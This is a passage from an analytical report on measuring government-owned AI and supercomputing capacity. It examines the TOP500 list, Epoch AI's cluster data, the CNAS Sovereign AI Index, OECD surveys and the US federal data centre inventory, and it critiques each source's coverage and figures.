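| US Department of Energy | El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora, Tuolumne | Research | 4,382 | 23.4% |
| National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen | LineShine | Research | 2,198 | 11.7% |
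| EuroHPC | JUPITER, LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 ACC | Research, but Leonardo Academic | 1,796 | 9.6% |
| Japanese public research institutes | Fugaku, ABCI 3.0 | Research | 587 | 3.1% |
| Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Alps | Research | 435 | 2.3% |
| University of Bristol, with state funding | Isambard-AI phase 2 | Academic | 217 | 1.2% |
| Eni | HPC7, HPC6 | Industry | 1,049 | 5.6% |
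| Other companies | Eagle, ISEG2, Discovery 6, Maximus-02 | Industry (2), Others (2) | 1,084 | 5.8% |

The label seems to describe the organisation that hosts the machine. EuroHPC owns all four machines in its row, but Leonardo, run by a consortium of Italian universities, is labelled "Academic" and the other three are labelled "Research".

Filtering for "Research" and "Academic" together works much better. It finds 13 machines, all public in at least a loose sense, though Isambard-AI's status depends on the terms of its grant. Further down the list, the filter would also include private universities, as Epoch AI's "public" category does. It also misses companies that a state may control, such as Eni. Eni's HPC6 and its newer, faster HPC7 together have over four times the Rmax of Leonardo, and counting them as state-owned raises Italy's total among these 19 machines from 241 to 1,291 petaFLOP/s.

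The site name is a better clue than the label, because the compilers often write the owner and the host side by side, as in "DOE/SC/Oak Ridge National Laboratory" or "EuroHPC/CSC". But it can also mislead. Lux entered the November list at number 14 with 221 petaFLOP/s, and its site name suggests that the whole machine belongs to the Department of Energy. According to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026), Lux comes from a partnership between the department and the chip maker AMD, and AMD can use about half of the machine's 3.5 million node-hours a year. This shows how the partners split the capacity, but not which of them bears the loss when the chips become obsolete.

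South Korea's NIPA-CL1, which was 20th in June, is a similar case. Its name contains the initials of a government agency, the National IT Industry Promotion Agency, but the web address in its entry belongs to NHN Cloud, a private company. Someone would have to read the contract to classify it.

The list's country field generally shows where a machine is located, so national totals include foreign-owned machines. Maximus-02 belongs to Core42, part of the Abu Dhabi group G42, whose investors include a state fund. Its 156 petaFLOP/s count towards the American total because it is in Buffalo, New York.

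A compiler can still use the list to count state-owned machines. The first 19 systems hold 63 percent of its combined Rmax, so looking up the owners of those systems and a few dozen more would cover most of the capacity without using the labels.

### Country shares from 2019 to 2026

The OECD used the November 2022 edition of the TOP500 in its 2023 blueprint. It reported that China had 32 percent of the systems and the United States 25 percent. By summed Rmax, the United States had 44 percent, Japan 13 percent and China 11 percent. China therefore ranked first or third depending on the measure, and the average American system on the list was about five times as fast as the average Chinese one.

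A few machines accounted for much of these national shares. Frontier then ran at 1.102 exaFLOP/s, about 23 percent of the whole list and more than half of the American share. Fugaku supplied about 9 of Japan's 13 percentage points. The shares include company machines, so they don't show how much computing power governments own.

The number of Chinese systems has fallen steeply since 2019, as the table shows. The 2019 figures come from CDRinfo, the June 2026 figures from the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), and the November figures from Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). The 2022 figures are system counts calculated from the OECD's percentages.

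| Edition | Chinese systems | American systems |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 227 | 118 |
| November 2022 | about 160 | about 125 |
| June 2026 | 30 | 162 |
| November 2026 | 18 | 163 |

The number of Chinese supercomputers on the list fell by nine-tenths because old entries dropped below the threshold as other countries' machines got faster, and owners in China submitted few new ones. China has certainly not lost that share of its supercomputers. In June 2026 Japan had 44 listed systems and Germany 41, both more than China. By November China ranked seventh.

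The last drop in that decline shows how little such counts can mean. China had 12 fewer systems on the list in November than in June. Only 27 systems were new in November, so 27 had to leave. At least one of the new systems was Chinese, so at least 13 of those that left were too. Those machines may not have changed at all, since the entry threshold rose between the two lists.

CTyun HPC, a new entry in the TOP500, is part of China Telecom's cloud platform and runs on Chinese processors and accelerators. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) calls it one of the most interesting new entries. China Telecom is state-controlled but sells cloud services commercially, so the machine probably belongs to a public corporation.

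The top ten did not change between June and November. Its five exascale machines belong to the US Department of Energy, EuroHPC and the Shenzhen centre. Fugaku and Alps are also publicly owned, while Eni has two of the remaining machines and Microsoft has one.

Growth lower on the list came largely from the public sector. The fastest new machine in November was Hangang, at South Korea's state-funded institute KISTI, which entered at number 12 with 342.6 petaFLOP/s, according to Tom's Hardware. Hangang and Lux together account for about two-thirds of the increase in the list's total, which rose from 18.73 to 19.57 exaFLOP/s.

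### What LineShine's first place changes

LineShine entered the list in first place in June 2026, making it the first system at a Chinese national supercomputing centre to lead since Sunway TaihuLight in 2017. The compilers' data give the site as the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen but do not show whether the central government, the province or the city is the economic owner.

For years before that, the list contained very little information about Chinese state machines. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that China was known to have several exascale-class systems but no longer took part. Many observers link this to American export controls. In April 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to seven Chinese supercomputing organisations, including the Shenzhen centre, and a published result could help foreign officials work out which chips a centre was using. LineShine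 runs on Chinese processors, so publicity is less risky for its owner.

LineShine seems to be a new machine rather than an old one that its owner finally disclosed. According to the Belgrade institute, it was revealed at a conference in Shenzhen in April 2026, and a second phase of construction that ran until mid-June brought it to around 47,000 processors. The core count on the list corresponds to 45,360 processors, so nearly the whole machine must have taken part in the test.

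LineShine alone had 11.7 percent of the list's combined Rmax in June, slightly more than all Chinese systems together had in November 2022. It is about 24 times as fast as TaihuLight, which has an Rmax of 93 petaFLOP/s. A chart of each country's fastest listed machine would show no change for China for years and then a large jump in a single edition. That chart would mislead an economist studying investment, because the spending took place over several years and paid for other machines too.

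But China's older exascale machines are still absent from the list. In November 2026 TOP500 noted that "no other big system from China was reported". The list therefore still understates China's total, though less severely than before, and nobody outside China can reliably estimate how much is missing.

First place is also weak evidence of a country's AI capability. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) cited experts who thought the result might reflect Beijing's wish to demonstrate self-sufficiency more than its standing in the AI race. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that a place in a published ranking does not establish that a system suits model training or that outside researchers can use it. It therefore treats national supercomputers, private clusters and commercial cloud regions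 as three different kinds of access, which seems right for the OECD's purposes as well.

### A thirty-year series for 56 countries

The list's greatest strength is its length. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, used it to build a series for 56 countries from 1995 to 2024, covering both the number of systems and their FLOP/s. They measured inequality between countries with the mean log deviation:

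**MLD = (1/N) × [ln(m/x₁) + ln(m/x₂) + … + ln(m/x_N)]**

N is the number of countries, x is each country's capacity and m is the average capacity. If four countries have 10 petaFLOP/s each, the result is zero. If one has 25 petaFLOP/s and the other three have 5 each, the average is still 10 but the result is 0.29. The measure is sensitive to countries with very little capacity, because the logarithm grows quickly as x approaches zero.

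Bianchini and colleagues found that capacity is concentrated in a handful of countries, with the United States and China far ahead, and that emerging economies barely appear. They also found that countries with more cumulative capacity had more breakthrough papers combining AI with supercomputing. They counted a paper as a breakthrough if it was among the 1 percent most cited and introduced a new term that later work took up. Perset hoped a single metric would allow this kind of correlation, though Bianchini and colleagues say that their data cannot establish cause.

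The finding on concentration is probably broadly right, but gaps in the list affect the details. The mean log deviation is undefined if any country has no capacity, because the formula would divide by zero. Researchers calculating it from the TOP500 must either leave out countries with no entry that year or give them a small invented value, and either choice changes the result. If they leave those countries out, the world could even look more equal when a country drops off the list.

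China's withdrawal also distorts the later years. Chinese centres were building large machines without submitting them, so the series understates China's capacity and probably how much the two leading countries hold together. For the count of systems, the effect could be the opposite, because China had by far the most entries in 2019 and its number then fell. The series also ends before LineShine. Because it includes company machines, it can't show whether governments' own capacity became more or less concentrated.

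### Small machines, secret machines and AI machines

With modern chips, the November entry threshold of 2.857 petaFLOP/s is quite low, even for a small country. KAIROS, at a computing centre in Toulouse, ranked 445th in June with 3.05 petaFLOP/s, and its core count corresponds to just 64 Nvidia GH200 chips. A government that owns nothing on the list may still have older equipment, ordinary processors without AI chips, or several clusters that are each too small to qualify.

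The list's minimum performance matters most for countries that spread their machines across several sites, as Thailand and Indonesia have done. Suppose ten universities each have 20 GH200 chips. None of them would reach 1 petaFLOP/s, so the country would have no entry. The same 200 chips in one machine would have reached about 8.5 petaFLOP/s and ranked around 200th in June. The list would also leave out a finance ministry's data centre full of ordinary servers, however large, because nobody runs Linpack on it.

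Counts of systems can instead be too high when an owner enters one installation in parts. Isambard-AI appeared twice in June, as phase 1 and phase 2, so the United Kingdom's count included two systems for what most people would call one supercomputer. Adding up Rmax avoids this if the parts share no chips.

Machines used for secret work can appear on the list. El Capitan is on it, and so was Sierra, its classified predecessor at Livermore. The list omits machines whose existence an agency won't admit, such as whatever the intelligence services use. Because the list covers some military computing but not all, the task force's military exclusion would have to be applied machine by machine.

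The biggest gap is in AI. Shilov noted in 2025 that xAI's and OpenAI's machines were missing. Eagle's score allows a rough estimate of the size of the omission. Eagle reached 561 petaFLOP/s with 14,400 H100 chips (inferred from its core count), or about 39 teraFLOP/s per chip. Colossus, xAI's cluster, had the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s in March 2025. At Eagle's rate, it would have reached about 7.8 exaFLOP/s, more than three times LineShine's score. Larger machines lose some speed to communication between chips, but even at half that rate Colossus would have ranked first by a wide margin.

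Colossus is private, so its absence does not directly affect a count of government-owned machines. Public laboratories have more reason to submit, since a high rank helps justify their budgets. According to the Institute of Physics Belgrade, all of EuroHPC's operational supercomputers were on the June list, including newcomers in Greece and Sweden. The list therefore probably covers large state-owned research machines well in Europe, and in the United States outside the secret agencies.

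The list covers national AI clouds less well. ABCI is on the list because it is also a research supercomputer. The IndiaAI Mission's chips could never appear as one entry, because they belong to 14 companies. Each company could submit its own cluster, but the entry would not link it to the mission.

### Whether MLPerf fills the gap

MLPerf tests AI performance directly, so in principle it could cover the machines that the TOP500 measures badly or misses, but in practice it doesn't do this for state-owned machines. Like the TOP500, it is voluntary, and most results come from chip makers, server makers and cloud companies, which can use good results to sell their products. A result from Nvidia's own cluster shows what its chips can do, but not whether any government has them.

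Public laboratories have occasionally taken part. From 2020 MLCommons ran a separate suite for scientific machines, MLPerf HPC, whose entrants included RIKEN (the institute that runs Fugaku), the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Only a handful of organisations entered each round, so a country's absence from the results is almost no guide to its capacity, and there are too few government entries to build even a partial national total.

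The mixed-precision results that TOP500 publishes cover government machines better. Eight of the ten machines with the highest HPL-MxP scores in June 2026 belonged to governments or EuroHPC, and the other two belonged to Eni and SoftBank. But this ranking has gaps too. Alps uses the same GH200 chips as JUPITER, and if it gained as much from mixed precision it would score about 3.4 exaFLOP/s, enough for seventh place. It isn't in the top ten, so the Swiss centre has presumably not submitted a result. JUPITER had no entry in the June HPCG ranking.

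## What researchers' compilations of public reports show

The TOP500 leaves out xAI's Colossus because nobody entered it. Researchers can include such machines by collecting company announcements, news articles and government press releases, then working out each machine's size from the details in them. Pilz and colleagues did this for AI supercomputers with all types of owner, so governments can be compared with companies. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) did it for government-backed projects, whoever owns the chips.

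### How Epoch AI's dataset came together

Pilz and colleagues searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" in successive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025. They also searched country by country, with phrases such as "Albania AI supercomputer", which should help with small states whose machines rarely make international news. The searches found over 20,000 web pages, and a language model, GPT-4o, extracted the names and chip counts of any machines mentioned. Removing duplicates left about 2,500 candidates, which the researchers checked by hand.

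The researchers added machines from existing lists, including the TOP500, the MLPerf results and Epoch AI's own database of AI models. For TOP500 entries, they inferred the number of chips from the core count. Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched for machines in mainland China and Hong Kong. An Epoch AI staff member rechecked more than 500 entries, focusing on Chinese systems, outliers and machines that were very large for their time.

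This produced 825 entries, of which 501 were qualifying machines from 2019 to 2025 and 225 were older. The other 99 did not meet the definition, 85 of them because they were too small. To analyse sectors and countries, the researchers also dropped 113 planned machines, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might be spread over several sites and 15 whose existence was doubtful, which left 470.

A list of state machines compiled from public reports could easily count the same computer more than once, because a ministry, a host university and a chip maker may each announce it under a different name.

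### Where the coverage estimate comes from

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the dataset covers 10–20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. They checked coverage mainly by comparing the chips in the dataset with public estimates of how many chips manufacturers had produced or shipped.

| Chip | Estimated production | In the dataset | Coverage as published |
|---|---|---|---|
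| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 20–37% |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
| Nvidia H20 (for China) | 1 million | None | 0% |
| Nvidia H800 and A800 (for China) | Over 200,000 | 2,000 | Under 1.5% |
| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Google TPUs | Over 4 million | 95,000 | Under 4% |
| All of these | 9.6–13.1 million | 1.2 million | 9–12.5% |

The percentages are rough. For example, the numbers in the first row work out to 18–33 percent, which doesn't match the percentage listed, so one column was probably updated without the other. The production estimates are even less reliable, because the TPU figure is based on one report about 2023 and an assumption that Google made as many TPUs in 2024.

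A comparison by company put the dataset's coverage at 14–16 percent overall, but coverage varied widely between companies. The dataset includes 149,000 of Meta's estimated 350,000 H100s and none of Apple's 180,000. For China, the researchers' total was between 10 and 20 percent of the market research firm IDC's in every year from 2020 to 2024. The researchers also looked for the machines behind the 25 largest known training runs and found a plausible match for about half.

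None of these checks measures what share of government machines the dataset includes. Pilz and colleagues think the dataset covers governments "much better" than industry because governments are more open about their projects, but they give no percentage.

### The public share of performance

The public sector's share of the performance in Epoch AI's dataset, measured at 16 bits, fell from about 60 percent at the start of 2019 to about 15 percent in March 2025. Epoch AI includes universities in the public sector. Summit and Sierra were among the leading systems at the start of 2019. Epoch AI later recalculated the shares for May 2025 and added 90 percent confidence intervals.

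| Sector | Start of 2019 | March 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | About 60% | About 15% | 9% (5–16%) |
| Public/private | Very little | About 5% | 11% (5–18%) |
| Private | Under 40% | About 80% | 80% (69–87%) |

The public share fell by six percentage points in two months and the mixed share rose by the same amount, while the private share did not change. Public and mixed machines together have about 20 percent in both versions. Epoch AI probably reclassified some machines or added jointly owned ones, since governments' actual share is unlikely to have fallen that much in one spring. Anyone quoting the state's share should therefore say whether it includes mixed ownership.

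To get the intervals, Epoch AI drew 427 machines at random from its list of 427, allowing repeats, and recalculated the shares, 1,000 times over. The ranges are wide because the shares depend heavily on a few very large machines. El Capitan's roughly 44 exaFLOP/s was about a quarter of all public performance in March 2025, if the public share was 15 percent. Resampling cannot correct for machines that nobody reported.

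In Pilz and colleagues' data, the leading public systems grew 1.9-fold a year (90 percent interval 1.6 to 2.2), compared with 2.7-fold (2.5 to 2.9) for the leading company systems. Public systems started out larger. Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government projects, cost about $600 million each, while Colossus, a company system, cost an estimated $7 billion. Large technology companies also build dozens of AI supercomputers to train models and serve millions of users, whereas a government usually builds a few for research.

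### Errors that matter for state-owned machines

Because public owners publish more than companies do, the dataset overstates their share. The size of the error depends on how much better the coverage of public machines is:

**True public share = share in the dataset × overall coverage ÷ coverage of public machines**

If the dataset covers 15 percent of all performance, the true public share in May 2025 depends on how much of the public machines' performance it covers. The share was 9 percent, as published, if that coverage is also 15 percent, 2.7 percent if it is half, and 1.4 percent if it is complete. Nobody knows which case is closest, but the first seems the least likely because it is hard for a ministry to buy a large supercomputer without announcing it. The fall in the public share since 2019 is probably real, because the bias toward public machines would have had to shrink a great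 deal to produce it.

Retired machines push the public share up a little more. Epoch AI says it calculates a running total of every cluster that had opened by a given date, and it lists decommissioned systems as eligible for its standard analysis. Summit therefore seems to count in 2025, although Oak Ridge had switched it off. Its 3.5 exaFLOP/s was only 2 or 3 percent of the public total, so the error is small for now, but it will grow as more old government machines close.

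The dataset leaves out small systems. By March 2025 its entry threshold had reached the equivalent of about 2,000 H100s, and very few national research centres outside the richest countries own that much computing power. The omission hardly affects the world total, but a country whose government owns only small clusters has no public-sector entry.

Many of the records are also incomplete. Of the 482 records that Epoch AI describes in its documentation, 98 percent have a sector and 95 percent a performance figure, but only 59 percent name the owner or the chip. Only 28 records, or 6 percent, include a reported cost. Around 196 records have no link to a source, almost the same number as have no owner and no chip type. These are most likely the Chinese systems.

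### China's machines in the dataset

Epoch AI removes the names of Chinese systems from its public data and rounds their figures to one significant digit. Pilz and colleagues say this is because Chinese websites cited in earlier reports had gone offline or started to carry malware. Epoch AI will consider requests from researchers it trusts for the full data.

Rounding to one digit can change a figure by up to a third. A cluster with 1,499 chips appears as 1,000 and one with 1,500 as 2,000. The errors should partly cancel in a national total, but rounding makes it impossible to match a record to a known machine or find out whether a city, a province or a national ministry owns it, so outsiders have to trust Epoch AI's sector label.

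Some Chinese records also lack a performance figure. One public system, which opened in 2023 according to the dataset, has about 200,000 chips and draws about 80 megawatts. Without a performance figure, it cannot count towards the sector shares. Frontier delivers 14.4 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits on 40 megawatts. If the Chinese machine were equally efficient, it would deliver about 29 exaFLOP/s and raise China's total in the dataset by 15 percent. The Chinese chips may well be less efficient, in which case the increase would be smaller.

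The comparison with IDC also suggests that the dataset overstates growth. The Chinese performance it records rose 3.5-fold between 2023 and 2024, from 42 to 146 exaFLOP/s, while IDC's estimate for the whole country rose only 1.7-fold, from 417 to 725. The dataset's coverage therefore doubled from 10 to 20 percent, and about half of the apparent growth came from finding more machines.

### Country shares

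In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, the United States had about 70 percent of total performance at the start of 2019 and about 75 percent in March 2025. China's share rose from 20 percent to about 40 percent at the start of 2022, then fell to 15 percent. The researchers are unsure whether the Chinese peak was real or a result of low coverage. The European Union had the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s in March 2025, or roughly 5 percent of total 16-bit performance. Pilz and colleagues write that the American total is almost nine times the Chinese one, but the ratio is lower in their own figures, whichever unit is used.

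Epoch AI reported almost the same American and Chinese shares for May 2025 and described Germany, Japan and France as marginal. These shares count machines by location, whoever owns them, so a German share of a percent or two could include many public machines or none. Filtering the data by both country and sector would list each state's machines, and outside China this is probably the best use of the dataset for the OECD's purpose. The list would still leave out any machine below the dataset's threshold.

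### What has replaced the dataset

Epoch AI now marks the GPU clusters dataset as "deprecated" and directs readers elsewhere. The dataset was last updated in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The latest sector shares are still those for May 2025.

The replacement, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026), tracks the construction of major AI data centres through satellite images, permits and public documents. This method can find sites their owners never announced. It works much better for company campuses, which fill whole fields, than for a national research machine in a hall at an existing laboratory. Satellite images also cannot show who owns the chips inside.

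Epoch AI has also begun to estimate ownership from chip sales. It found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. The remaining 29 percent includes all governments as well as companies such as xAI and CoreWeave, so governments' share is at most 29 percent and probably much lower.

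Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, compared with 15 percent for China in the older dataset. The gap could be explained by differences in what the figures cover. The newer one is for a later date, goes by the buyer's nationality and includes chips for all uses, while the older one covers known large clusters in China. The sales method seems better for national totals because it does not depend on owners' announcements. But it cannot yet measure what a finance ministry or a weather service owns, because it only separates out the largest buyers.

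### What counts as a project in the Sovereign AI Index

The methodology memo for CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) sets out three tests for a project. First, a government must give it material support, which requires both a document (such as a law, contract or grant agreement) and a contribution of money or resources. Second, the project must explicitly aim to treat domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset. Third, it must involve a substantial investment in infrastructure, models or data. Infrastructure projects with a published budget need at least $2 million of government money, and model and data projects need at least $250,000. If no budget is published, the researchers judge whether the investment is substantial from the hardware and how state money reaches the project.

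The CNAS index leaves out the United States and China. To be included, a project must have been announced or become active on or after 1 December 2022. Older facilities qualify only if they have since received AI-specific upgrades, a new AI purpose or new investment. A new cluster does not qualify, however powerful, if its sponsor never mentioned national interests. Programmes that subsidise access to a company's chips qualify if the chips are in the country or its region. The index therefore lists government activity, which may not involve state-owned hardware.

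A regional scheme gets one entry, but a country that hosts a facility within a wider programme gets its own, as Finland does for LUMI. States and provinces can also have separate entries. This is useful for tracking who is doing what, but adding up the chips in all the entries could count some twice.

The first version of the index had 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post by index co-author consensusdrift. The August 2026 update initially gave 185 projects, as CNAS reported, and the page now gives 184. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 41 new projects in the first half of 2026. The index grew by 45 after April, so at least four of the additions were older projects that the researchers had missed.

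Infrastructure makes up 59 percent of the projects, models 32 percent and data 9 percent. The number of infrastructure projects is uncertain. CNAS describes the percentages as shares of 184 projects, which gives about 109 infrastructure projects. But it also says that it counts a project in every category it spans, which should push the total above 100 percent, and the three shares add up to exactly 100. The roughly 63 model projects that CNAS mentions would also be 34 percent of 184, not 32. If the percentages are instead shares of all the category labels, there are about 116 infrastructure projects.

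By mid-2026 the projects were spread over 67 countries, 40 percent of which had only one. India had the most, with 11. The investment that governments and companies have disclosed is far more concentrated. The ten largest spenders account for about 90 percent of it, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds.

CNAS warns that these totals combine announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the documents often do not distinguish between them. A country that announces a ten-year programme can therefore outrank one that has already built a machine.

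### How good the records are

The index's web page lists the projects alphabetically. The table shows the first five infrastructure entries, with each one's theoretical peak performance at 64-bit precision.

| Project | Country | Chips | Peak performance | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1HealthAI | Spain | Not specified | Not specified | $97.1 million |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | United Arab Emirates | More than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Not specified | $3.54 billion |
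| Adastra2 | France | 112 AMD MI300A | 4.06 petaFLOP/s | $26.45 million |
| African Compute Initiative | South Africa | Not disclosed | Not given | About $4.2 million |
| Helios | Poland | 440 Nvidia GH200 and 24 H100 | 30.44 petaFLOP/s | Not specified |

Five entries are too few to estimate how complete the whole index is, but their gaps are predictable. The Spanish and South African machines are still in development, and their sponsors may not have chosen or announced the chips. The Abu Dhabi cloud's entry includes a chip count, so a reader who found out the exact Blackwell model could calculate a speed. None of the five entries includes a speed at the low precisions that matter for AI.

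Abu Dhabi also accounts for 97 percent of the money in the table, and most of its budget must have paid for something other than the 4,000 announced chips. If the whole index is similar, a ranking by spending mostly reflects how a few very large programmes describe their budgets.

Only the entry for Adastra2, an addition to France's national supercomputer in Montpellier, lists chips, performance and a budget. The listed performance of 4.06 petaFLOP/s does not match the 112 MI300A chips. AMD rates each chip at about 61 teraFLOP/s at 64 bits, so together they should have a peak of about 6.9 petaFLOP/s.

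The machine's power draw also suggests that fewer than 112 chips took part. The entry lists 36.6 kilowatts, or 327 watts for each of 112 chips, which is low for a chip that AMD rates at 550 watts or more. If only 64 chips took part, the peak performance and power draw both make sense, at 63 teraFLOP/s and 572 watts per chip. The peak includes a small contribution from the ordinary processor cores built into each MI300A. Servers with this chip usually hold four, so 64 chips would fill 16 servers exactly.

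The performance and power figures therefore almost certainly describe a Linpack run on about 64 chips, while the figure of 112 chips covers the whole partition. The centre may have tested only part of the machine or added chips later. Either way, each figure can be correct, but an analyst who estimated AI capacity from the peak speed would get little more than half the true number.

Helios passes the same test. Its peak speed works out to 69 teraFLOP/s for each of its 440 GH200 chips, close to what Nvidia's specifications imply. The benchmark presumably excludes its 24 H100s. CNAS could run this check in a few minutes per entry on every record that has both a chip count and a speed.

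Adastra2's budget works out at $236,000 per chip, several times a plausible price, so it probably covers other equipment or an earlier phase. CNAS grades its certainty about each project from A to C and excludes those graded C, but it does not publish the grades. Publishing them would help, although a grade for a whole project would not show that two of its numbers refer to different hardware.

### More state projects and a smaller state share

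CNAS counted one project in January 2023 and 184 by mid-2026, while Epoch AI found that the public share of performance fell steeply. Both can be true, because governments can add a lot of computing power and their share can still shrink if companies' computing power grows faster.

Epoch AI estimates that the total performance of public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year from 2019 and that of private clusters 2.7-fold. At those rates, if public clusters started with 60 units of performance and private clusters with 40, they would have about 2,500 and 21,500 units after six years and four months. The public share of the total would fall from 60 to about 10 percent, even though public performance would have grown about 40-fold.

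The size of a typical project also matters. Even if each of the 109 infrastructure projects in the index had 1,000 H100s, far more than Adastra2's 112 chips, they would have 109,000 in total, compared with about 200,000 AI chips in Colossus alone in March 2025.

Many of the new projects also add nothing to the public sector's share because companies own the hardware. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for investments that governments outside the United States support or facilitate. According to Epoch AI, these made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of the projects. CNAS counts India's mission, with its 38,231 rented chips, as an infrastructure project, but the mission leaves the state's own capacity at zero.

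The two sources overlap little in time or place. Epoch AI's sector shares end in May 2025, while CNAS dates 92 of its 184 projects to between July 2025 and June 2026, and many of those are still under construction. The largest public machines in Epoch AI's data are American, but the CNAS index excludes the United States. It therefore omits El Capitan, the biggest single contributor to the public share.

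The state's share may have risen since May 2025 as some of these projects opened. A large recovery is unlikely because the share held by the five largest American companies is growing, but a small one is possible. Public figures are not enough to tell, because Epoch AI has stopped updating the dataset that measured the state's share and CNAS does not add up the performance of the projects it lists.

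## What governments' own surveys and registers show

Epoch AI and CNAS had to rely on what owners chose to announce about each machine. A government can ask its own agencies, which should know what chips they bought and when they switched them off. The OECD tried a survey in 2022. The United States has kept an inventory of federal data centres since 2010, and the EU has collected reports from large data centres since 2024. These efforts give a fair idea of how much a government can find out about itself, though none aimed to count the state's AI chips.

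### The OECD's 2022 survey

In March and April 2022 the OECD's expert group asked people who knew about AI compute whether they or their organisation currently measured how much they had. The percentages cover only the 78 of 118 participants who answered that question. The head counts below are calculated from the percentages.

| Answer | Share | People, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, with metrics and tools in place | 27% | 21 |
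| Some metrics, but not regularly | 22% | 17 |
| No metrics or tools | 31% | 24 |
| Don't know | 20% | 16 |

The OECD describes its 118 survey responses as "complete responses" in one place and as coming from people who "partially or fully completed" the survey in another. The second description must be right, since some questions had fewer than 80 answers.

Thirty-seven percent of respondents came from companies, 30 percent from universities and 20 percent, or about 23 people, from governments. Nearly a quarter were in the United States and 14 percent in Canada. About six people, or 5 percent, were in Asia, which has some of the world's largest state-owned machines, and about two were in the United Kingdom.

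These answers cannot produce a national total because the group asked whether people measured their compute, not how much they had. The group also had no list of organisations to sample from. Anyone with the right knowledge could reply, so two colleagues might both describe the same cluster while nobody from another ministry replied.

A proper random sample would not have worked much better. Suppose one agency in a country owns 5,000 AI chips and 99 others own 10 each, for a total of 5,990. If a statistician picks 20 agencies at random and multiplies their combined chips by five, there is an 80% chance that the sample misses the big owner and the estimate is 1,000. Otherwise the estimate is 25,950. The estimates average out to the true total, but neither is close to it. In business surveys, statistical offices deal with this problem by questioning every large firm and sampling only the small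 ones. The same method would suit computing, where a few machines hold most of the capacity.

The "don't know" answers are probably the most useful part of the survey for anyone designing a census. Even among respondents who knew the subject, one in five did not know whether their organisation measured its compute. Many also did not know what share of their organisation's costs went on AI compute. The OECD reports 37 percent, but its percentages for that question add up to only 71, so the figure may be unreliable. A form sent to a ministry's general address would probably get even more "don't know" answers.

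### What the blueprint proposed to collect

The blueprint that followed in 2023 listed possible indicators, which the expert group described as still under discussion. The table shows those for computing clusters and public spending, along with what else would be needed to count state-owned machines.

| Topic | Proposed indicators | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Memory, processors, co-processors, cores, power consumption | Model and number of AI chips |
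| Ownership | Number of data centres, public or private, domestic or international | Owner of each machine, and its level of government |
| Speed | Scores on Linpack, Graph500 (a test of data-heavy work) and MLCommons' tests | A figure for machines that never took a test |
| Use | Share of available capacity in use for AI, number of users and where they work | A common definition of "in use" |
| Cost | Total cost of clusters, split into purchase and operation | Year of purchase |
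| Public spending | Percentage that each ministry spends on compute, and the split between its own machines and cloud | Amounts of money |

The last row matters because percentages of different budgets cannot be added up to get total spending. A ministry that spends 2 percent of a €50 billion budget on compute spends €1 billion, while one that spends 10 percent of a €1 billion budget spends €100 million. The second ministry would rank far higher by percentage despite spending a tenth as much. The percentages may still show how much priority each ministry gives to computing.

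The blueprint also suggested counting a country's partnerships with cloud companies and the international computing programmes it takes part in. These are easier to find than chip numbers, but one partnership might cover a few servers and another a whole national cloud.

The OECD expected that much of the data would not be public, or that nobody would have added it up nationally. It proposed that companies, governments, national statistical offices, academics and the OECD collect the data together, using the same terms and metrics everywhere. Its specific suggestion for the statistical offices was just to look into what they were already doing to measure AI compute.

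There is a good case for giving statistical offices a larger part in this measurement. They can usually oblige organisations to answer, must keep individual answers confidential, and already maintain lists of the bodies that belong to government. But *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, an OECD working paper by Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025), reports that many offices track how widely organisations use AI, while their surveys do not yet explicitly cover investment. A firm that uses a chatbot through a website counts as an AI user even if it owns no AI chips.

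### The American inventory of federal data centres

The US inventory of federal data centres is probably the longest-running attempt by a government to count its own computing sites. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, started it in 2010 to find data centres that agencies could close. A 2014 law known as FITARA required 24 agencies to report their sites. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the results every year.

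The early figures below come from GAO's *Data Center Optimization* (2021) and the last from GAO's *Data Center Optimization* (2023).

| Date | Data centres that agencies reported |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 432 |
| July 2010 | 2,094 |
| August 2016 | 5,607 |
| August 2018 | 5,916 |
| Start of fiscal year 2020 (October 2019) | 2,596 |
| Start of fiscal year 2022 (October 2021) | 1,746 |

The number rose almost fourteenfold in twenty years and then fell by 70 percent in about three years. GAO attributes part of the rise to OMB's use of several definitions between 1998 and 2016. Most of the fall also came from a change of definition.

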